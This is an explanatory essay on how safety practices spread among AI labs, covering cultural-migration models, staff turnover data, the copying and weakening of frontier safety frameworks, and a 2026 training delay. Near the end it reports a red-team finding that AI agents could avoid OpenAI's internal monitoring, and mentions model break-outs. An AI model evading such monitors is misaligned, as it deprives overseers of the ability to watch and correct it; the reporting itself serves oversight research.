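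Mesoudi measures the difference between groups with a statistic called F_ST, which compares how often two members of the same group agree with how often two people from all the groups combined agree. In the example, two colleagues chosen at random share an opinion 55% of the time, averaged over the two labs, and two people chosen from the combined staff do so 50.5% of the time. The difference is 4.5 points out of a possible 49.5, so F_ST is about 0.09. It would be 1 if colleagues always agreed and all the disagreement was between labs, and 0 if every lab had the same mix of opinions.

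In Mesoudi's simulations, five groups each began with their own variant, so all the variation was between groups (F_ST = 1). When people moved at random and never changed their views, the difference between groups disappeared within 300 rounds at a migration rate (m) of 0.01, within 30 at 0.1 and within 10 at 0.3.

### How a little conformity keeps groups different

Human societies have exchanged migrants for thousands of years and are still very different, so something must counteract the mixing. Mesoudi suggests acculturation, in which newcomers' views shift towards those of the group they join. In the model, this happens through conformity. After each round of migration, everyone looks at n randomly chosen members of their own group. If k of them hold the most common view, the observer adopts it with probability k/n + a(1 − k/n), where a is the strength of conformity. A researcher who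 sees that three out of five colleagues hold a view will adopt it 60% of the time if a is 0, 68% of the time if a is 0.2, and always if a is 1.

Small values of a turn out to be enough. These are the approximate differences that remained in the long run when everyone looked at five people:

| Chance of moving each round (m) | Strength of conformity (a) | Remaining difference (F_ST) |
|---|---|---|
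| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

For comparison, Mesoudi cites an average F_ST of 0.08 between societies for questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and 0.09 for versions of a folktale, so an F_ST of 0.35 is a large difference. Conformity fails to preserve differences if too many people move. Above m = 0.5, hardly any difference survives, however strong conformity is. Conformity also fails to preserve differences if people look at too few others. At m = 0.3, no difference survived at any value of a when observers looked at only three people.

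The groups in these simulations started out completely different, which makes their differences easier to preserve. Labs A and B are much more alike. With a = 0.2 and n = 5, one round of swapping 100 people and then conforming would narrow the gap between them from 30 points to 28, compared with 24 without conformity. The gap would still eventually close. With the stronger conformity from the earlier example (an exponent of 2), the same round would widen the gap to 44 points (20% and 64%), and the labs would eventually settle at about 2% and 98%. Nobody can say which of these results is closer to the truth without knowing how strongly researchers conform.

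Studies of migrants show that acculturation is common but slow. Mesoudi finds that people who moved after the age of 14 rarely adopt their new country's values completely, but their children often move about halfway towards them. In a study of immigrant families in the United States, 13 of 26 attitudes had shifted at least halfway by the second generation and 23 by the fourth. Trust shifted more than family and moral values did. A researcher who changes employer at 35 has more in common with the migrants than with their children. She might start writing up failed tests within a month because everyone on the new team does, but still have the same opinion about the risk of catastrophe five years later.

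Mesoudi chose conformity because it seemed the most plausible mechanism, but acknowledges that no research had tested how individual migrants learn, and that they may copy teachers or celebrities instead of the majority. Kunst and Mesoudi add that expatriates with sought-after skills have more bargaining power than other migrants and may feel less pressure to conform. A famous researcher whom three companies are trying to hire is in a similar position. Kunst and Mesoudi also point out that existing residents change when newcomers arrive, though most research has ignored this. A prestigious recruit could therefore change a lab's culture more than the lab changes the recruit.

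Newcomers acculturate less if they mostly talk to each other. Mesoudi adds this to the model as the chance that all the people someone learns from already share one view. The higher that chance, the weaker the effect of conformity. If a lab hires a whole team from a competitor and keeps it together, the team's old habits may survive for years.

### Spreading and sorting

People don't choose employers at random. Suppose labs A and B each have 1,000 staff, of whom 300 at A and 600 at B are safety-minded. If 100 safety-minded people leave A for B because they think B is more careful, A then has 200 safety-minded people among 900 staff, and B has 700 among 1,100.

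| | Lab A | Lab B | Both labs together | F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 60% | 45% | 0.09 |
| After 100 from each lab swap at random | 33% | 57% | 45% | 0.06 |
| After 100 safety-minded people leave A for B | 22% | 64% | 45% | 0.17 |

Random swapping makes the labs more alike, while sorting nearly doubles the difference between them, though nobody changes their mind in either case. An outsider who surveyed both labs before and after the sorting might conclude that B's staff were adopting its culture and that A's culture was decaying. Catching this mistake requires results from both labs, which show that the combined figure is still 45%.

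Sorting can still cause views to spread later. The next graduate to join lab A will meet fewer colleagues who worry about safety than she would have the year before, and the next to join lab B will meet more. If newcomers copy their colleagues, even ones chosen at random, the two graduates become less likely to agree about safety.

### Moving to better-off groups

The anthropologists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd think this kind of selective movement is a major cause of cultural change. They argued in a 2008 *Nature* essay that people move to societies that offer "a more attractive way of life", and that this spreads the ideas and institutions that made those societies attractive (quoted in Hawks, *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*).

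Boyd and Richerson modeled this idea in 2009. In their model, people tend to move from worse-off groups to better-off ones and then adopt the local norms. If local learning is strong enough to keep the groups different, the norms that make a group attractive end up more common overall but never eliminate the alternatives. If migration is stronger than local learning, the result depends on how attractive each norm is and on the groups' initial sizes.

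Labs A and B can illustrate this too. Suppose 100 people leave A for B only because B pays better, so 30 of them are safety-minded, the same share as at A overall. B's share falls from 60% to 57%. If the newcomers then adopt B's attitudes until 60% of them are safety-minded, B returns to 60%, and the share across both labs rises from 45% to 46.5%. If A had paid better, the same process would have lowered the combined share to 43.5%. Differences in pay can therefore cause concern about safety to spread or decline.

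In the 2009 model, though, a norm spreads by making its group attractive. A reputation for caution may attract some researchers, but a less careful lab may attract others with faster releases and larger bonuses. Safety norms would then spread only if the careful lab also offered something else, such as more computing power or more interesting colleagues.

Hawks has two objections that seem relevant to AI companies. First, a large, cosmopolitan society may learn little from immigrants because it already has most of their ideas, and the same may be true of frontier labs that have hired from each other for a decade. Second, institutions work only if people share the behaviour they depend on, so a small amount of corruption can undermine a system that relies on widespread honesty. For example, a company that trusts engineers to report their own failed tests depends on nearly all of them doing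 so. Direct evidence for the theory is also scarce. *Re-examining Balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* considers whether rice farmers in Bali spread good irrigation practices by moving to more productive areas, and judges this plausible but finds little evidence that they moved.

Attractive groups can also lose the habits that made them attractive. In Mesoudi's second model, members of a cooperative group give up some of their own payoff to help the group and to punish those who don't. The group's success attracts outsiders, none of whom cooperate, at a rate of up to 10% a round. With a conformity strength of about 0.4, newcomers adopted the local habit quickly enough for cooperation to survive. At 0.1, cooperation collapsed within about 100 rounds, whereas with no conformity it took several thousand, because once newcomers were the majority, conformity spread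 their habit instead. When people copied whoever was doing best, stronger punishment helped because it left freeloaders worse off. In a lab, such punishment might be a manager refusing to launch a model until the team has written up its tests.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The best-known case of possible sorting is the founding of Anthropic. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Two other prominent staff members, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, said they were leaving too. According to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021), Anthropic had $124 million in funding by June 2021 and called itself an AI "safety and research" company,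 while OpenAI was a "research and deployment" one.

People often say that the most worried researchers left OpenAI to build a safer lab. OpenAI's announcement neither confirms nor refutes this. The only difference it mentions is over the balance between products and research, and it quotes Amodei telling colleagues that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. But companies rarely publicize disagreements when they announce departures, and the founders' choice of the word "safety" suggests that safety mattered to them.

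If the founders were more safety-minded than the colleagues they left behind, their departure reduced OpenAI's share of safety-minded staff, at least for a while. OpenAI also hired replacements. It announced that Mira Murati would take on a role that included making AI safer, and Leike joined within weeks to lead its alignment team. When Leike left for Anthropic a little over three years later, his move may have had the same effect as the 2020 departures. Nobody surveyed OpenAI's staff before and after either departure, so the size of any change is unknown.

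Not everyone who moved to Anthropic stayed. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, went there in August 2024 to focus on alignment and left about six months later. Coxon's stay was even shorter. People who leave so soon have little chance to absorb their colleagues' habits or pass on their own.

### Later moves in several directions

Safety specialists have kept moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports the move of Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in mental distress. But OpenAI has also recruited from Anthropic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, it appointed Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness, a job that deals with severe risks from its models and had already attracted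 attention for its unusually high pay.

Scandinaro's move could make the two labs more alike if he brings Anthropic's habits with him and has the authority to introduce them. It also suggests that not everyone who cares about safety ends up at Anthropic. Someone who thought OpenAI was the more reckless company might expect a safety job to do the most good there.

Many of the most famous recruits have not gone into safety work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). In June, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led DeepMind's Gemini models, left for OpenAI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Two of Jumper's former colleagues soon followed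 him. Recruits like these add to a lab's prestige, so outsiders may pay more attention to its safety practices even if the recruits have no interest in those practices.

Researchers sometimes return to a lab they left. Three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, a company Murati set up after leaving OpenAI, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026). Someone who returns has seen how another company works and already has friends at the lab who might listen, so she should be better at spreading new habits than a newcomer with the same experience. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens at AI labs.

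Some former lab staff work for outside evaluators such as METR, which grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. An evaluator can also carry ideas without changing employer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a placement in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. Such visitors are very few, but one who works inside several labs can compare their habits directly, which most employees cannot do.

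All these moves made the news because the people or the companies were well known. They are a poor guide to the thousands of ordinary moves, which probably do more to mix researchers across labs or sort them into different ones.

### What job records show

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracked how many new employees were still at each company two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023.

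| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The last column assumes that people left at a steady rate. These losses are near or above 0.1, the value Mesoudi treats as typical for migration, so random mixing could erode the differences between labs within a few years if nothing opposed it.

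SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic (reported in Fortune, 2025). These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem that researchers prefer the lab with the safest reputation. SignalFire's researchers expected part of the imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable young company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff who were ready for a change. The ratios also cover engineers in general, most of whom do not work on safety.

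The best current figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, and that in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

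Five current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan why people were leaving. Some mentioned cash offers, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Others regretted that a research lab had turned into a product team. Nolan doesn't report anyone leaving over safety. Five people can't speak for everyone who left, but if they are typical, movement between labs sorts researchers by how much they value money and open-ended science, and by attitude to risk only insofar as it correlates with those preferences.

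Growth may matter more than departures. According to Zeki, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Even if nobody left, people hired within the past year would make up 60% of these staff at Anthropic, 49% at OpenAI and 21% at DeepMind. If lab B grew by 152% in a year and its recruits had the same attitudes as lab A's staff, the safety-minded share of its staff would drop from 60% to 42%.

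Anthropic's figure of 60% is above the level at which conformity stops preserving the existing culture in Mesoudi's model, but the comparison depends on how long a round lasts. Newcomers would swamp the existing culture if people reconsider their views once a year, but if they do so every month, newcomers make up only about 7% of the staff in each round, and fairly weak conformity could absorb them. Recruits may also have chosen Anthropic because they already agreed with it. Samuel Marks has remarked that senior employees at AI developers are the most concerned, which would make equal sense if the early staff were worried and later recruits less so on average, or if people became more worried the longer they stayed.

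Larger datasets cover more companies but are less specific to frontier labs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to map AI workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It identified AI jobs by keywords, so its network includes banks, carmakers and Walmart. The top 10% of companies by AI hiring made 56% of hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. New hires also rose slightly more than proportionally with past hires. In the United States, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones.

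If a few companies hire most of the people who move, their norms will reach more of the field than anyone else's. But Li and colleagues also found that the most central companies changed often. In the United States, about 27% of them lost their central position each year, compared with about 10% in the network of other jobs. A company's safety norms may therefore not keep this advantage for long. The data end in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the present competition for researchers.

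*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI workers who change jobs bring something useful to their new employers. The study used over 460 million job records to trace AI workers moving between some 16,000 American companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from others that had invested in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for investment in traditional information technology. But the hiring companies gained little unless the previous employer had few layers of management and experimented a lot. Wang and colleagues think workers at such companies learn a wider range of tasks and so have more to pass on.

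Safety skills might spread in the same way. An engineer who has designed and run a dangerous-capability test and argued with a product manager about the result could probably set up a similar process elsewhere, while one who only filled in a form could not. But productivity does not measure safety culture, and a company can adopt a new colleague's methods without giving her the power to stop a launch.

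### An older movement from universities to companies

Many leading researchers first came to companies from universities. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used the affiliations on papers published between 2000 and 2020 to follow the careers of 60,701 AI researchers. About 8% began in universities and switched to industry. They averaged 4.2 citations per paper, compared with 1.3 for those who stayed in academia. Researchers who worked on deep learning were more likely to switch. A quarter of those who left a job at one of the five top-ranked institutions went to companies.

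Researchers who moved to companies therefore took their prestige with them. A student in 2020 who imitated the most-cited deep learning researchers would often have been imitating employees of Google or Facebook. If those researchers had adopted their employers' attitudes to risk, their prestige could have helped spread those attitudes back to universities, but the study has no data on attitudes.

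### Opinions before and after a move

None of these datasets can distinguish sorting from acculturation. Suppose that 30% of lab A's staff and 60% of lab B's are safety-minded. A group of 100 people moves from A to B, and a survey a year later finds that 55 of them are safety-minded. If 55 were safety-minded before they left, the move only sorted them. If only 30 were, the group has since become almost as safety-minded as B's staff. The job records would be the same in both cases.

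The before-and-after survey of newcomers suggested earlier for measuring conformity would also settle much of this. An outside organisation would probably get more honest answers, since new recruits may hesitate to tell an employer that its precautions look inadequate. The survey would also need to include people who had not moved, in case a frightening incident during the year had changed everyone's mind.

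An easier but cruder test would use published papers. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who joined a company with a similar one who stayed in academia, and compared their citations before and after the move. A study of moves between labs could use the same method but replace citations with the share of each person's papers that concern safety. If movers' papers already resembled those of their new colleagues before the move, that would suggest sorting. If they became more similar only afterwards, that would suggest acculturation or a change of duties. This test is getting harder to run, however. Nolan notes that DeepMind has tightened its internal review and delays some sensitive papers by six months, and that the new rules made it especially hard to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. A researcher who moved there might therefore stop publishing on safety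 while still working on it.

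## How labs copy each other's safety practices

A lab can copy a rival's safety policy without hiring any of its staff, because the policy is usually on the rival's website. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some of those companies were copying, but others had promised governments a framework by a fixed date. A few jurisdictions have since begun to require one.

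### Three reasons why organisations grow alike

*The iron cage revisited*, by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (2000, first published in 1983), argues that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same field similar. "Coercive" pressure comes from the law and from anyone else an organisation depends on. "Mimetic" pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy someone who seems to know. "Normative" pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from job to job.

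Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their cases. WNET, a public television station in New York, was struggling with budget cuts under the Reagan administration. It relied on government money, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters. All three pressures were at work, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

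In a lecture that shares the paper's title, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) says that fierce competition on performance is enough to make organisations alike. The other three processes matter where competition isn't enough, and imitation matters most where success is "either ambiguous or unpredictable". Competition between frontier labs is fierce, but it mostly rewards what a model can do, and success at safety is much harder to see.

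### Imitating a successful neighbour

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the same problem mathematically in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002). In one of their examples, people drink less where their neighbours disapprove of drinking, and the group does better, so members of other groups may copy its norms.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, restate the model in a form that suits two labs. Let x be the share of a lab's staff who write up their failed safety tests. Those who don't write reports receive a payoff of

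1 + gx

and those who do receive

1 + gx + s(x − x̃)

The term gx is the benefit that reports bring to everyone at the lab. The last term is personal, and it is positive only when the share of report writers exceeds a threshold, x̃ (x-tilde). Where few people write reports, those who do might look like troublemakers. Where nearly everyone does, the exceptions look careless. With g = 1, s = 0.2 and x̃ = 0.5, the payoffs are:

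| | Writes reports | Doesn't write reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A, where everyone else writes them | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Lab B, where nobody else does | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Nobody at either lab gains by changing alone, though payoffs at A are about twice those at B. In the model, each person compares themselves with someone else and adopts that person's habit with probability ½ × (1 + β × (the other person's payoff − their own)). If β is 0.5, an employee of B who looks at someone from A starts writing reports 78% of the time, compared with 48% for one who looks at a lone report writer at B. If A's staff never change, report writing takes over lab B as long as at least about 1% of the comparisons that B's staff make are with people at A.

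The habit can still fail to spread if there are too many groups to watch. When hundreds of groups all pay equal attention to each other, one good example is too small a share of what each group sees to make it adopt the habit. If each group watches only a few neighbours, the first can influence the second, and the habit spreads from group to group. The frontier labs resemble the second case because they are few and watch each other closely.

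The cascade depends on people learning quickly compared with the rate at which groups mix. Boyd and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to critics who had assumed slower learning and found that cultural transmission could make it harder for cooperation to evolve. When Boyd and colleagues made copying 20 times stronger in one simulation, the share of variation that lay between groups rose from about 20% to about 80%. Collins (2012) objects in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection* that a norm that spreads inside its new group must benefit the individuals there, so it is misleading to credit the success of the group. Whether to call the process group selection hardly matters for AI labs, but the objection suggests that a practice that helps a whole company can still fail if it makes work harder for the first engineers to try it.

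The model also assumes that people can see who is better off. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* points out that one gang of fishermen can copy another's radios, because the antennas are visible, but might never copy its effective bookkeeping. Much of what makes a lab safe is, like bookkeeping, hard for other labs to see.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has found a way to make the benefits of its practices visible. Many recruits join because of some responsible practice, he writes, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei calls the overall process a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for a company in the lead.

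He gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the story being true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they want to seem a good fit at Anthropic. Rival companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. They might adopt a good practice because of this mistake and drop it when they discovered the error. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that a company has to race in AI capabilities to lead this way, which pushes its rivals to race too.

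### The first three frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It developed the idea with help from ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR. The first framework therefore also borrowed some of its ideas from microbiology and a small circle of specialists, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's professional route.

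OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It kept the central idea that test results should trigger safeguards, but replaced the single level for each model with separate ratings for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above "medium" in any category after safeguards, or continue developing one that rated "critical".

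Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It assessed each risk separately, as OpenAI did, and set rising levels of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Anthropic did. It left persuasion off its list of risks and added the ability to speed up AI research. Boyd and Richerson's model allows for a group combining norms from different neighbours in this way.

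It seems very unlikely that three companies independently invented such similar policies within eight months. Nobody could yet know whether the policies worked, and that kind of uncertainty can lead companies to imitate each other. But imitation was not the only pressure toward similar policies. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and gave them a list of headings that included "responsible capability scaling". ARC Evals had also tested early models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies had heard from some of the same experts.

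### Deadlines and laws

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. No court could enforce the commitments, but Powell counts informal regulation as coercive too, and several governments were waiting for the frameworks.

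Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025, and Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft. They could have copied Anthropic at any time in the previous 17 months, but they all published at the deadline. This timing is the best evidence in this history for one of the three reasons over the others. xAI said it would finish its framework within three months, but took about six.

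Safety frameworks later became part of regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to write and follow one. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

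| Date | Step | What stayed the same | What changed | Reason that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | Levels of precaution, from biosafety | Applied to AI models | Shared professional ideas |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Test results trigger safeguards | Separate ratings for four risks | Imitation, with some government pressure |
| May 2024 | DeepMind's framework | Separate risks, levels of security | AI research added, persuasion left out | Imitation |
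| February 2025 | Frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | Thresholds and safeguards | Each company chose its own thresholds | Informal government pressure |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | EU code and California law | Companies write their own frameworks | Legal consequences for ignoring them | Law |

In the last step, lawmakers copied the labs, so a company covered by California's law can no longer just delete its framework. But each company still writes its own, so it can weaken the contents and still meet the legal requirement to have one.

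### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

Powell concedes that the theory needs an account of how established practices lose influence. The frontier frameworks are a good test case because several labs wrote that they might relax their safeguards if a rival did.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception that let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own requirements, but would acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

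DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field did the same. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause similar to Anthropic's but with stricter conditions. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

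The argument for such clauses is that a careful lab that holds back after a careless one has released something equally dangerous would lose customers and influence while making the public hardly any safer. This argument is reasonable for one lab but works less well when several labs follow it. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1% to 3%, and each further lab that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Four such labs could each truthfully call their own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 5%, adding as much risk as the first release did.

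OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, and one company released a dangerous model with a score of four, the others could drop from nine to five. If that company's score later fell to two, the others could drop to three. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone else. This process differs from the one in Boyd and Richerson's model because nobody has to admire the careless company or think it is doing well.

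Three labs adopted or widened these clauses within about six months, so they may have copied each other. But they also faced the same competitors, including Chinese developers whose models were improving quickly, and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

### Promises that became weaker

Labs have also weakened their frameworks without invoking such a clause. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked, saying it would handle that risk in other ways. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that model to no longer cover sophisticated insiders.

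The largest change came in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This was the reasoning behind the clauses about rivals, which had now become part of the main policy. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them.

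Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its original promise to pause, even at great expense. The promise was worth very little if the company would have rewritten the policy first, which now looks more likely than it did in 2023. A detailed risk report at least gives outsiders something to check.

Labs did not loosen their safety frameworks as uniformly as they had adopted them. Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list of risks. The labs would not have moved in opposite directions on the same risk if they were simply following each other. Commercial competition explains the weaker promises better than any of DiMaggio and Powell's three reasons why organizations become alike, since each of the larger changes gave a lab more freedom to keep up with its rivals.

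### The training delay of November 2026

In the second half of 2026, the labs began competing to look cautious. OpenAI acted first. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after one of the summer's break-outs. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside examiners with access like an employee's. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day as Amodei's essay, reported that Altman said OpenAI would match this commitment. Two days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported him saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it.

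On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

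OpenAI published its own proposal within hours, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. InfoQ describes it as two safety principles for the whole industry. OpenAI probably wasn't copying the delay, given how quickly it responded. On 18 November it had already published a new safety framework covering a model's whole life, and 30 November was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. More likely, both companies had been preparing announcements for weeks in response to the same public alarm. InfoQ also notes that Amodei, in a footnote, credited OpenAI with assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer, so Anthropic is not always the lab that others follow.

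A delay is harder to copy than a set of principles, because it uses up time that a rival can spend training. The forum user StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But a delay can set one company back and still do little for the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

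The delay would matter more if it became a norm. For that, other labs would have to see that Anthropic had paused without losing staff, customers or investors. They could start to judge this in January, when Anthropic plans to begin training, though many other factors could explain the outcome of a single six-week pause.

### Adopting a document and changing conduct

Organisations can adopt a policy for the sake of appearances. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* explains that they conform to "rationalized myths", widely shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. When an organisation adopts the expected policy but carries on working as before, sociologists call this decoupling. By 2025 a serious AI company was expected to have a safety framework, so having one had become weak evidence that the company worked carefully.

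Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is a small example of the gap, because the company did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. In August, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

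Frameworks also appear to have changed what labs do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May and OpenAI in July, both under their frameworks. They might have added the safeguards anyway, but they had at least committed in their frameworks to run the tests and decide beforehand what a bad result would mean.

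METR has examined Anthropic's risk reporting more closely than most outsiders can. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

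METR helped invent these frameworks and has worked inside Anthropic, so its criticism is unlikely to come from hostility. If METR is right, Anthropic's clean record is weak evidence that its procedures work, and as models improve, the procedures could fail at Anthropic and at any rival that copied them.

Two days later METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, when the testing began. OpenAI changed its practice after this inspection and says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6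 Astra.

Some critics think much of the labs' caution is for show. One commenter quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using public fear to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open models or China. Amodei has answered the general charge by saying that Anthropic has given up revenue and large parts of its lead "at many points" to follow its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't. Real concern and a wish to look careful could easily exist in the same company. An engineer may run a test because she is worried about the result, while an executive approves the budget because the test will look good in a risk report.

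Embedded evaluators could narrow the gap between what labs write and what they do, because they can see practices that a rival reading a website can't. They could also help good practices spread if they are free to describe what they find, but so far they are only partly free to do so. The public version of METR's review omits some of the examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so engineers at other labs cannot check their own systems for the same faults.

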